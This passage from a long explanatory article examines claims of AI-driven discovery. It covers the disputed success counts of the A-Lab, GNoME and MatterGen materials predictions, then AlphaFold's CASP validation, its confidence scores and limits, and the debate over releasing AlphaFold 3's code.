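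For each target, a language model trained on 33,343 published recipes looked for similar known compounds and suggested up to five sets of starting powders. A second model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the slurry and baked it for four hours. Then they ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

A neural network identified what was in the powder. It had been trained on simulated X-ray patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements, with 200 variations of each. A second program checked the answer by fitting the pattern in more detail. If the target made up less than half the sample, another algorithm used the reactions seen so far to plan a better recipe.

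For example, early attempts at CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further, because turning them into the target would have released only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, whose conversion to the target released 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. However, Szymanski and colleagues report that only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes they tried produced their targets.

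### How X-rays identify a crystal

The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that bounce off successive layers reinforce each other only if the extra distance travelled to the deeper layer and back is a whole number of wavelengths. This condition is Bragg's law, nλ = 2d sin θ, where n is a whole number, λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle at which the beam meets them. Laboratories commonly use X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For layers 4.2 ångströms apart and n = 1, sin θ is 0.183 and θ is about 10.56 degrees. Instruments record twice that angle, so a peak appears at 21.1 degrees.

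The grains of a powder face in every direction, so one scan picks up all the layer spacings. The positions of the peaks give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

To test a proposed structure, chemists use Rietveld refinement. A program calculates the pattern the structure would produce, then adjusts details such as the layer spacings and the amount of each substance until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. But the program only tries the structures somebody gives it, and a different structure might fit just as well. A complicated structure also has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit better even when it is wrong.

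### Old mixtures that look like new compounds

Leslie Schoop at Princeton, Robert Palgrave at University College London and their co-authors went through all the A-Lab's reported successes. They found that the most common problem was that the A-Lab had probably made a known, disordered material and identified it as a new, ordered one (Leeman, Liu et al., *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024).

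Mg₃NiO₄ shows how this can happen. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion, with magnesium and nickel atoms sharing one set of positions at random. The predicted compound has the same positions, but nickel occupies only the corners of each cube, so layers that are half nickel alternate with layers that are all magnesium.

These layers are 2.1 ångströms apart, half the spacing in the Bragg example. At 21.1 degrees, reflections from neighbouring layers are exactly half a wavelength out of step. In the random mixture, every layer is the same on average, so the reflections cancel and there is no peak. In the ordered compound they cancel only partly, which leaves a peak.

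The A-Lab's pattern has no peak there. The size of the repeating unit also suggests a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide, and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second. So the sample had the intended proportions, one nickel atom to three magnesium, but in a form that chemists have studied for years.

X-ray data sometimes can't show whether a material's atoms are arranged in the predicted order. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. One A-Lab target was a compound of lead, oxygen, tin and antimony, with the tin and antimony predicted to be in a regular order. Leeman and colleagues could fit the data with a known disordered version and some leftover tin oxide. For another target, the peak that would have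 shown the predicted order lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

Leeman and colleagues sorted the faults into four types and counted them in the 36 samples where the target supposedly made up more than half the powder. People had helped to make two of these samples. Some samples had several faults.

| Fault | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where several peaks had no explanation |
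| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, fitted with its metals disordered |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, which matches a known disordered compound |
| The compound was already known | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Their own fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ suggested that about a third of the sample was unreacted starting powder and the rest was two known compounds. They accepted only three of the A-Lab's compounds as correctly made, or 5 per cent of the 58 targets. One was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound with the improved recipe. Other chemists had already reported all three, but too recently for them to be in the prediction software's data.

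Leeman and colleagues had to trace the A-Lab's data from published graphs, and they say their own fits are not definitive. They also say that some of the predicted ordered compounds might exist but need a different recipe. They have not shown that every sample lacked its target, but they didn't need to, because a pattern that known substances explain equally well is not evidence of a new one.

### What the correction changed

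In its first reply, the Berkeley group conceded that the A-Lab fell short of human standards, but called it "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues objected that the A-Lab had not proved that the substances could be made.

Nature published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was not new even to the platform because it had been included in the training data by mistake.

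The team then refitted the remaining 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this work. The official score is now 36 out of 57, or 63 per cent. A summary line on the paper's public archive copy still lists 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

The critics' count of three is still far below 36, partly because the two groups define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a sample if it contains either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. The corrected paper therefore still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a success, among the compounds that people made by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's samples. Leeman and colleagues don't count disordered versions, because disorder can change a material's magnetism, conductivity and usefulness as a catalyst. Their definition seems better for judging the predictions, since the database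 predicted the ordered crystal. The looser definition is reasonable for testing only whether robots can follow a recipe and make roughly the right substance.

### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

The same issue of Nature included a much larger set of predictions from Google DeepMind. Its system, GNoME, uses neural networks to estimate the energies of candidate crystals. Conventional calculations check the promising ones, and the results help train the next round of networks. DeepMind announced 2.2 million structures more stable than the known alternatives, and listed 384,870 of them as stable when they were also compared with each other. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that GNoME had trained on crystals with up to four elements but could find ones with five or six, which is difficult for people.

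DeepMind called this an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, replied that it was a list of proposed compounds and that a compound becomes a material only when it has some use. They found "scant evidence" of entries that were new, believable and useful.

Some entries are impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11 per cent of the list.

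Disorder is a bigger problem. The calculations place a definite atom at each position, so they can't easily represent a position that is half terbium and half samarium. They also find the lowest energy at absolute zero, whereas most of these powders form in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. When two elements share positions equally and at random, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV, and an ordered arrangement will usually survive only if it saves more energy than that.

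GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, with terbium and samarium in separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms), so little would drive them into separate positions. The symmetry of the predicted crystals suggests that this problem is widespread. The four most common symmetry types on the list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, a point through which you could reflect every atom onto an identical one. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of structures. Artificially sorting atoms into separate positions would produce this difference.

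Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure. Even if a quarter of the list were strikingly new, ten random picks would include none of the new entries about one time in 18, so this sample alone can't rule out tens of thousands of real novelties. A known structure with different elements in it can also be a new compound. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some real discoveries and think the overall compositions are credible.

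*Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reviews better ways to handle disorder in calculations, both conventional and AI-assisted. But the established methods take so much computing that they are hard to use on hundreds of thousands of candidates.

### MatterGen and an oxide from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystal structures that should have a property the user requests, such as hardness. Its developers acknowledged the problem with disorder. To show that the system worked, their collaborators made one of the proposed crystals, TaCr₂O₆, a hard oxide of tantalum and chromium, but the metals in the sample were disordered.

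Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the sample had the same structure as a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, which chemists first reported in 1971. That oxide was in the reference data the developers had used to check for novelty. The two published structures look different because their axes point in different directions, but rotating one by 90 degrees makes them match. Their repeating units differ in size by no more than 0.6 per cent.

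The developers had published their X-ray data, so Juelsholt could refit it. Their fit had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the peaks, and so does replacing heavy atoms with lighter ones, so a mistake about one can produce a mistake about the other. With realistic vibrations, the new fit gave a tantalum share of 43 per cent of the metal in the sample, closer to the known oxide's 50 per cent than to the intended compound's 33. Juelsholt cautions that the new figure could also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument.

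Nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed. But when two elements can mix in any ratio over a wide range, countless unreported compositions are possible, and most are of no interest. A new ratio could still matter if it worked better, but the known oxide is slightly stiffer, with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 181 gigapascals, compared with 169 for MatterGen's. Juelsholt could not identify any other published MatterGen predictions as known compounds, except for some iron oxides that the developers had flagged as probably disordered.

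### Stable, made, new and useful

These announcements combined four claims that need different evidence. A calculation predicts whether a compound is stable, but stability doesn't guarantee that anyone can make it. Eleven of the A-Lab's 17 remaining failures involved reactions that were too slow. A compound also doesn't have to be stable to be worth making. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts indefinitely and has many uses.

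To show that they have made a compound, chemists have to identify what is in the sample. To show that it is new, they have to search earlier work for the same compound, including disordered versions and different ways of writing the same structure. To show that it is useful, they have to measure some property and preferably compare the result with that of the best existing material.

| | GNoME's list | The A-Lab's targets | MatterGen's oxide |
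|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Calculated for ordered crystals | Calculated for ordered crystals | Predicted for the ordered crystal |
| Made | Very few so far | 36 of 57 by the team's count, 3 of 58 by the critics' | A disordered version, with less chromium than intended |
| New | Some probably are, but nobody knows how many | Claim withdrawn | At most a new ratio in a known series |
| Useful | Not shown | Not tested | Hard, but a known relative is stiffer |

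*From prediction to realization* estimates that researchers had made only several hundred of the millions of structures that AI had predicted.

### The arithmetic of rare discoveries

Large-scale prediction also makes each success harder to trust, even when the test used to confirm it seems accurate. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidates and only 10 are truly new. Its test correctly passes 90 per cent of the new ones, which is 9. It also wrongly passes 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 that pass, or about 15 per cent, are new, so most of the discoveries the laboratory announces are false.

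A more sensitive test would hardly help, because even if it caught all 10 new materials, only 17 per cent of the passes would be real. Reducing the false-pass rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise that figure to about 65 per cent. Choosing better candidates would also work. If 100 of the 1,000 were new, two-thirds of the passes would be real.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the original 15 per cent to about 77 per cent if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Fitting the same X-ray data again with the same ordered structure would not be such a test, because if the sample is disordered and the X-ray data can't show it, the second fit will be wrong for the same reason as the first. Biologists who use AI to search DNA databases similarly struggle to tell a discovery from something a colleague already knows.

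### What chemists normally ask for

Chemistry already has rules that address much of this. According to Leeman and colleagues, the American, German and British chemical societies require evidence of a new material's composition as well as its structure. To determine composition, researchers commonly fire electrons at a sample and identify its elements from the X-rays they give off.

This works well only if the sample is nearly pure. The A-Lab mixed its ingredients in the right proportions, so a sample made entirely of by-products and unreacted powder could have the same overall composition as the target. Chemists therefore usually try to make a pure sample before claiming a new compound. The A-Lab's threshold of 50 per cent was far below the usual standard.

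Researchers also deposit the structure in a public database, in a standard file that other software can read. A record can be short. The Crystallography Open Database's *Information card for entry 1001091*, for another tantalum chromium oxide from 1971, gives the formula, the original paper, and the dimensions and symmetry of the repeating unit, which anyone can use to look for a match. Sharing the original measurements is just as important, as the two disputes show. Juelsholt could download MatterGen's data, while Leeman and colleagues had to trace the A-Lab's data from graphs.

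The program checkCIF automatically checks structure files for faults, such as missed symmetry, but it can't determine whether a different substance would explain the same data. Leeman and colleagues quote other crystallographers' warning that a plausible structure, a good fit and a clean checkCIF report together do "not justify the attribute 'correct structure'". Juelsholt thinks the referees of the MatterGen paper should have caught the motionless atoms, since inspecting such numbers is essential to reviewing a crystal structure.

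When X-rays can't distinguish two elements, neutrons sometimes can, because they scatter off the nuclei instead of the electrons. In one family of phosphates, neutron measurements showed that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of two positions it shared with zinc or cobalt. A single crystal also gives much clearer data than a powder, but growing one doesn't always work. These extra checks are slow, so a laboratory that makes two compounds a day would soon have a backlog.

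### Robot laboratories since the A-Lab

Many newer robot laboratories have goals that are easier to check. *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cleans a reactor between runs and carries samples between the reactor and an instrument that separates and weighs the molecules in them. The robot's yields and purity matched those of human chemists. The team estimate that one robot running several reactors could produce up to 12 times a chemist's weekly output, but they extrapolated this from timings.

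A new platform at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology will test thousands of variants of materials for solar cells and similar devices, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. A laboratory that wants a more efficient solar cell can measure the efficiency directly. It can improve a known material without having to prove the result is new.

The University of Toronto has about 50 self-driving laboratories. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report*, which covers the year to March 2026, lists hydrogen-production catalysts and fatty particles that deliver drugs. It also says that a spin-out company finds cooling fluids about 100 times faster than conventional methods. The consortium describes itself as still in its building phase. Its annual report to funders is weaker evidence than data other chemists can check.

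Other systems have trouble with the physical work. AutoLabs uses AI agents to turn a chemist's ordinary-language description of an experiment into instructions for a robot. R&D World reports that the robot could fully carry out two of the five test experiments.

People still do much of the work in these laboratories. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports on machines that run experiments around the clock. At the A-Lab, people filled the powder bottles, cleaned the sample holders and stepped in when a machine failed. Szymanski and colleagues report that its stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9 per cent over a year and a half, and they describe the faults in their paper and its supplement.

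## Protein structures from AlphaFold

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. By 2021, experimenters had measured the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. GNoME's crystals show a similar gap between prediction and experiment, but biologists trusted AlphaFold's predictions far more, mostly with good reason. They already ran a regular contest in which nobody could look up the answers, and AlphaFold 2 won it by a wide margin in 2020.

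A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the residues cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years. People had been trying to predict the shape from the order for more than 50 years.

### A contest with hidden answers

The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which biologists have held every two years since 1994. It works like this:

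1. Experimenters who have just solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence. They keep the structure itself out of papers, preprints, talks and databases.
2. The organisers publish the sequence. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically have three weeks to submit their predictions.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure. Under the rules on the contest's website, CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the parts they judge.

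Before CASP, developers usually tested their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful people can drift towards an answer they know. Physicists hide their own data from themselves for the same reason, but in CASP other people hold the answers.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and compares the position of one carbon atom in each residue. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that are within 1 ångström of their measured positions, repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. If the figures are 60, 80, 90 and 98 per cent, the GDT is 82. A prediction with one badly misplaced loop can still score well, whereas the loop would dominate an ordinary average of the errors.

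AlphaFold 2 raised the median of the best scores in the 2020 round above 90. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The contest also ranks teams by how many standard deviations they score above the average entry, added up over all the targets. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 by that measure, and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 92.1.

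### Why nobody had to follow the network

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's design. The system first collects related sequences from other organisms. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues. It updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both residues to a third, because the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A second stage places the residues in space, and the whole process then repeats several times, starting from the previous result.

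AlphaFold's weights come from training, and nobody can trace why the network put a particular residue where it did. Jumper and colleagues looked at the intermediate structures for two proteins. In one, the parts took their correct shapes early. In the other, a coronavirus protein, the shape changed several times and settled only near the end.

Biologists could accept AlphaFold's results without following how it reached them because each result is a simple claim about where a protein's atoms are. A crystallographer can check that claim without knowing anything about the network.

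The difficulty of CASP's targets also mattered. On the 23 with no recognisable relative among known structures, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Baker's group averaged 0.61 (*Protein Structure Prediction*). Ordinary test sets can be much easier than they look. *Calpha* (2026), a project to teach a general-purpose language model to fold proteins, used 200 structures released in early 2025 as one of its tests. Copying the closest structure in the training data scored 0.844 on them. That is almost the same as AlphaFold 2's score, but only AlphaFold 2's is evidence that a system can do more than look up known structures.

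Crystallographers soon had evidence of their own. An X-ray detector records the strength of each reflected wave but not its phase (where the wave is in its cycle), and crystallographers need both to calculate a picture of the molecule. They can borrow phases from a similar structure, but if that structure is badly wrong, the picture usually makes no sense. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's predictions worked after every available measured structure had failed. A wrong prediction would be very unlikely to work by luck.

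The CASP result had limits. It covered only 87 protein domains (parts that fold as a unit), and DeepMind had entered as a human team, which allowed its staff to intervene. Jumper and colleagues also ran AlphaFold on 3,144 chains whose structures had come out after its training data ended, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms. That test wasn't blind in CASP's sense, but it was much larger and used whole chains. Both tests measured overall accuracy, so a biologist can't use them to determine whether a particular prediction is accurate.

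### Reading the confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It estimates another score, LDDT, which can be calculated only if the structure has been measured. To calculate LDDT, a program finds pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure, checks what fraction of those distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four fractions. During training, a small extra part of the network learned to predict LDDT from the network's internal numbers.

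Jumper and colleagues compared the predicted score (pLDDT) with the actual score for 10,795 chains. The best-fitting line was actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17. A chain with a pLDDT of 90 therefore had an actual score of about 88.6 on average, close to the prediction. Individual chains varied a good deal around the line, with a correlation of 0.76.

LDDT only compares nearby atoms, so two halves of a protein can each score highly even if the prediction joins them at the wrong angle. A second measure, the predicted aligned error, addresses this problem by estimating how far off one residue's position would be if you aligned the predicted and real structures at another residue.

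Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental*, structure determination, give a useful translation of pLDDT into distances:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
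| Below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |

Suppose AlphaFold predicts a protein of 300 residues. The first 150 form a compact domain with a pLDDT of 94. The next 20 form a long, loose strand with a pLDDT of 40. The last 130 form a second domain with a pLDDT of 85, which seems to rest against the first. The predicted aligned error is about 2 ångströms for pairs within either domain and 20 for pairs that span the two.

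The overall fold of each domain is probably right. If the protein resembles those in the table, about 15 residues in the first domain and 29 in the second are off by more than 2 ångströms. These may be overestimates, since the table also counts errors from whole domains being out of place. The protein is probably floppy where the picture shows a ribbon, and the ribbon's shape there is meaningless. The contact between the domains is the most tempting part of the picture to use but the least reliable, because an expected error of 20 ångströms means the prediction gives no real information about how they fit together. A biologist who designed a drug to fit between them would be relying on an arbitrary arrangement.

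### Checking predictions against the raw data

Most tests compare a prediction with the structure that an experimenter deposited, which is itself an interpretation of X-ray data. Some people had suggested that AlphaFold might be closer to the truth where the two disagreed. To find out, Terwilliger and colleagues used electron density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are. They calculated 102 high-quality maps using AlphaFold's predictions as starting points instead of the deposited structures, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

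The deposited structures matched the maps much better than the predictions did, with average correlations of 0.86 and 0.56. Part of the gap arose because some predictions were slightly bent or had whole domains out of place. After the researchers smoothly warped each prediction towards the deposited structure, the predictions' average correlation rose to 0.67.

Experimenters fit their structures to the same X-ray data, which gives them an advantage in this comparison. Proteins also flex, so two correct structures can differ. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore looked at 926 pairs of structures of the same protein crystallised in two different ways. The two structures in a pair typically differed by 0.6 ångströms. AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the deposited structures by 1.0 ångströms, so flexibility can't explain all of that difference.

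They also examined the side chains of residues with a pLDDT above 70. Side chains stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry. About 20 per cent of AlphaFold's side chains pointed in a clearly different direction from those in the deposited structure, and 7 per cent of all the side chains examined were incompatible with the map. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Published papers about the 102 structures discussed 733 residues by name, and 53 of these (also 7 per cent) were incompatible with the map, so AlphaFold was no more reliable for the residues biologists cared about most.

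Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that people should treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm important details by experiment. DeepMind's scientists had taken a similar view of their own examples. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) predicted the shape of an enzyme that helps control blood sugar. They noticed a residue that might act as a gate to the enzyme's active site and presented this as an idea to test.

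The amount of testing a predicted structure needs depends on its use. An error of 1.1 ångströms hardly matters when searching for a protein's distant relatives, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 ångströms, but it could ruin an attempt to fit a drug into the protein's binding pocket. A sensible certificate for an AlphaFold prediction would therefore state the intended use as well as the confidence score.

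### Keeping predictions and measurements apart

If predictions are hypotheses, people need to be able to tell them from measurements. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, has refused purely computed models since 2006. AlphaFold's predictions are in a separate database at the European Bioinformatics Institute, which colours each residue by the confidence of its prediction. A measured structure has a Protein Data Bank code such as 7waa, while a prediction has the identifier of the protein's sequence. People can search both together on the archive's American website, which marks the predictions as computed models and lets users exclude them.

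A measured structure also comes with experimental data. Terwilliger and colleagues could recalculate the maps because the original experimenters had deposited their X-ray measurements. A predicted structure comes without such data, so a sceptic can check it only by running the network again or doing the experiment.

Predicted and experimental structures are easier to confuse once somebody downloads a file, because both use the same format. AlphaFold stores its confidence score, pLDDT, in the column where a crystallographer would put the B-factor, a measure of how blurred each atom is. A high number in that column can therefore mean either a confident prediction or a blurred atom. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that the two main crystallography packages now convert between pLDDT and B-factors.

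Mixing predicted and experimental structures would also make later tests less reliable. Jumper and colleagues made AlphaFold more accurate by training it partly on its own confident predictions, chosen from about 350,000 sequences, but they knew which examples were predictions. If unlabelled predictions got into the archive, developers would train new systems on AlphaFold's mistakes and then mark those mistakes as correct when the systems repeated them.

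### Where the predictions stop being reliable

AlphaFold gave confident predictions, with a pLDDT above 70, for 58 per cent of the residues in human proteins. Some of the rest are failed predictions, but many belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 to 50 per cent of human residues are disordered. They found that low pLDDT identifies disordered regions about as well as the best specialised software. They caution that some of these regions take a definite shape when they bind to another protein, so a low score can't show that a region is always disordered.

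Proteins with several shapes are harder, because AlphaFold may predict one shape with high confidence and give no sign of the others. The 2024 round of CASP had ten targets with more than one distinct shape. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape. In another challenge, on a flexible link of six residues, none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

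AlphaFold can also miss the effects of mutations. A single changed residue can stop a protein from folding, but it barely alters the hundreds or thousands of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on. AlphaFold may therefore predict the normal shape for a protein that no longer works. In the 2022 round, however, several groups correctly predicted that one mutation would make two copies of a protein swap parts.

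Drug designers mainly need to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein. Drug companies gave the 2024 contest four sets of unpublished data, covering 228 complexes. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, did better than every competing team. Its median error was just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist would need about that accuracy to choose the next compound to make, so roughly half of its predictions were good enough for that purpose.

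Those sets were fairly easy, though, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already contained related complexes and fragments of many of the compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy fell dramatically for unfamiliar complexes. A system can do well on familiar complexes by relying on similarities to its training data, which will not help with a new type of drug.

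The teams were also poor at predicting how tightly the compounds bind. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.42, which means a method would put about 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The organisers then gave everyone the measured structures and asked them to try again. The results did not improve, so better structures alone evidently won't solve this problem.

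Confidence scores need separate testing for each of these uses. When two proteins bind each other, AlphaFold scores the predicted interface, but the score isn't a probability. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts it into one by fitting a curve that relates scores to how often the predicted interface was good. If 60 per cent of past predictions with a similar score were good, a new prediction gets a 60 per cent probability of being good. These probabilities are reliable only if the new proteins resemble the ones used to fit the curve.

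Other AI systems may have no useful confidence score. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without it, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 is far better at this. In 2024 one group generated about 8,000 AlphaFold models for each of many targets, and the model with the highest confidence typically scored only 0.02 lower than the best one on the 0-to-1 version of LDDT.

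### What happens when the test becomes too easy

CASP has largely achieved its aim for single proteins. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because most predictions already agree with experiments about as well as the experiments allow. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that every fold was predicted correctly by at least one team. For RNA, however, nearly all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available, and the best AI methods were no better than older ones.

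The organisers therefore changed the 2026 contest to focus on the failures. Their rule of thumb in the CASP call for targets is that a protein probably isn't hard enough if AlphaFold 3 can produce a good model of it. This is a good way to encourage progress, but it makes the scores harder to use as a certificate. A low average in 2026 won't mean that predictions of ordinary proteins have got worse, and a biologist with an ordinary protein will learn less from the results.

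The first reports came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes of antibodies with their antigens. The team's software runs several prediction engines and picks the best result. The centre announced the rankings itself, and a first place doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate. In 2024, even the most successful approach to immune complexes did poorly on three of eight targets.

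CASP also depends on people who have an interest in the outcome. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, is on its scientific advisory board. In a July post on a forum for volunteers who donate computing time to protein research, boboviz (2025) quoted a STAT report that DeepMind would fund the contest for about a year with a one-time gift. Neither arrangement gives DeepMind the answers in advance, so this is a smaller worry than it would be in a contest with public answers. But the organisers choose the targets and categories, and it would be healthier if they didn't need money from a leading competitor's employer.

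A slower problem is that experimenters now use AlphaFold to solve the structures against which predictions are judged. The X-ray data still limit how far a prediction can mislead them, but where the data are blurred, experimenters may keep what AlphaFold suggested. This influence can also be useful. In 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures. Future assessors will still need to know which parts of a structure came from the experiment alone.

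### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code along with the paper, but in May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in Nature without the code. The new system could predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Readers got a long description, including pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in a form a computer can't run. They could also use a website, but at first it allowed only ten predictions a day and a limited choice of small molecules, so drug researchers couldn't try their own compounds.

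Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter of protest. They pointed out that Nature normally expects authors to share the code behind their main claims, and said that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. Nature's editors replied that much research happens in companies that never publish it, and that they wanted such companies to keep submitting their work to peer review. DeepMind also had a commercial reason for caution, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to design drugs. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code in the next six months. It did so that November, but gave the trained weights only to academics who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use.

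The public website let outsiders measure AlphaFold 3's accuracy on proteins while its code was still private. In the 2024 CASP round, predictions from the website went through the same assessment as everyone else's and were a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2's. But outsiders could not find out why the system failed on a particular target, or test it on molecules that the website didn't accept.

A trained model has several parts, and each one lets outsiders do something different:

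| What the developers share | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A website | Measure accuracy on the inputs it accepts |
| A written description | Judge the method and try to rebuild it |
| The code | Look for mistakes and train the system again |
| The weights | Run the exact model on any input and study its failures |
| The training data | Find out whether a test case was really new |

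By this standard, the original AlphaFold 3 paper was incomplete. DeepMind's reasons may justify withholding something from the public, but the paper still lacked necessary evidence. DeepMind could at least have shared the code with the referees in confidence.

Other groups built their own systems instead of waiting. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released the first version of Boltz two months later. Tamarind Bio's *Structure Prediction*, a catalogue of software the company hosts, describes Chai-1 and the later Boltz-2 as reproductions of AlphaFold 3. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) reports that an open-source version called OpenFold3 followed in October 2025.

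Rebuilding these systems is a form of replication. If another team can train a new network from a published description and get similar accuracy on hidden targets, the method works and doesn't depend on a trick only DeepMind knows. The critics were right that this takes months, but a skilled team could evidently do it from the description, whereas Huygens had to see Boyle's pump before he could build one.

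Agreement between the systems about a single protein is weaker evidence. They were all trained on the same archive and have similar designs, so they may make the same mistake, as the London and Dutch pumps probably did. An experiment is a better check on a prediction than another network.

The training data may soon become the hardest part to inspect. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the OpenFold3 project is working with drug companies to train on their structures, which will stay private. This could improve predictions where they most need it, because the public archive has too few examples of proteins with drug-like molecules. But a chemist who gets an impressive prediction for a new compound won't be able to check whether a closely related compound was in the training data. CASP could have the same problem. Drug companies supplied its four large ligand sets in 2024, and in future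 the organisers will have to ask whether a company has already given the same compounds to someone training a model.

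## Medical images: signals no doctor can see

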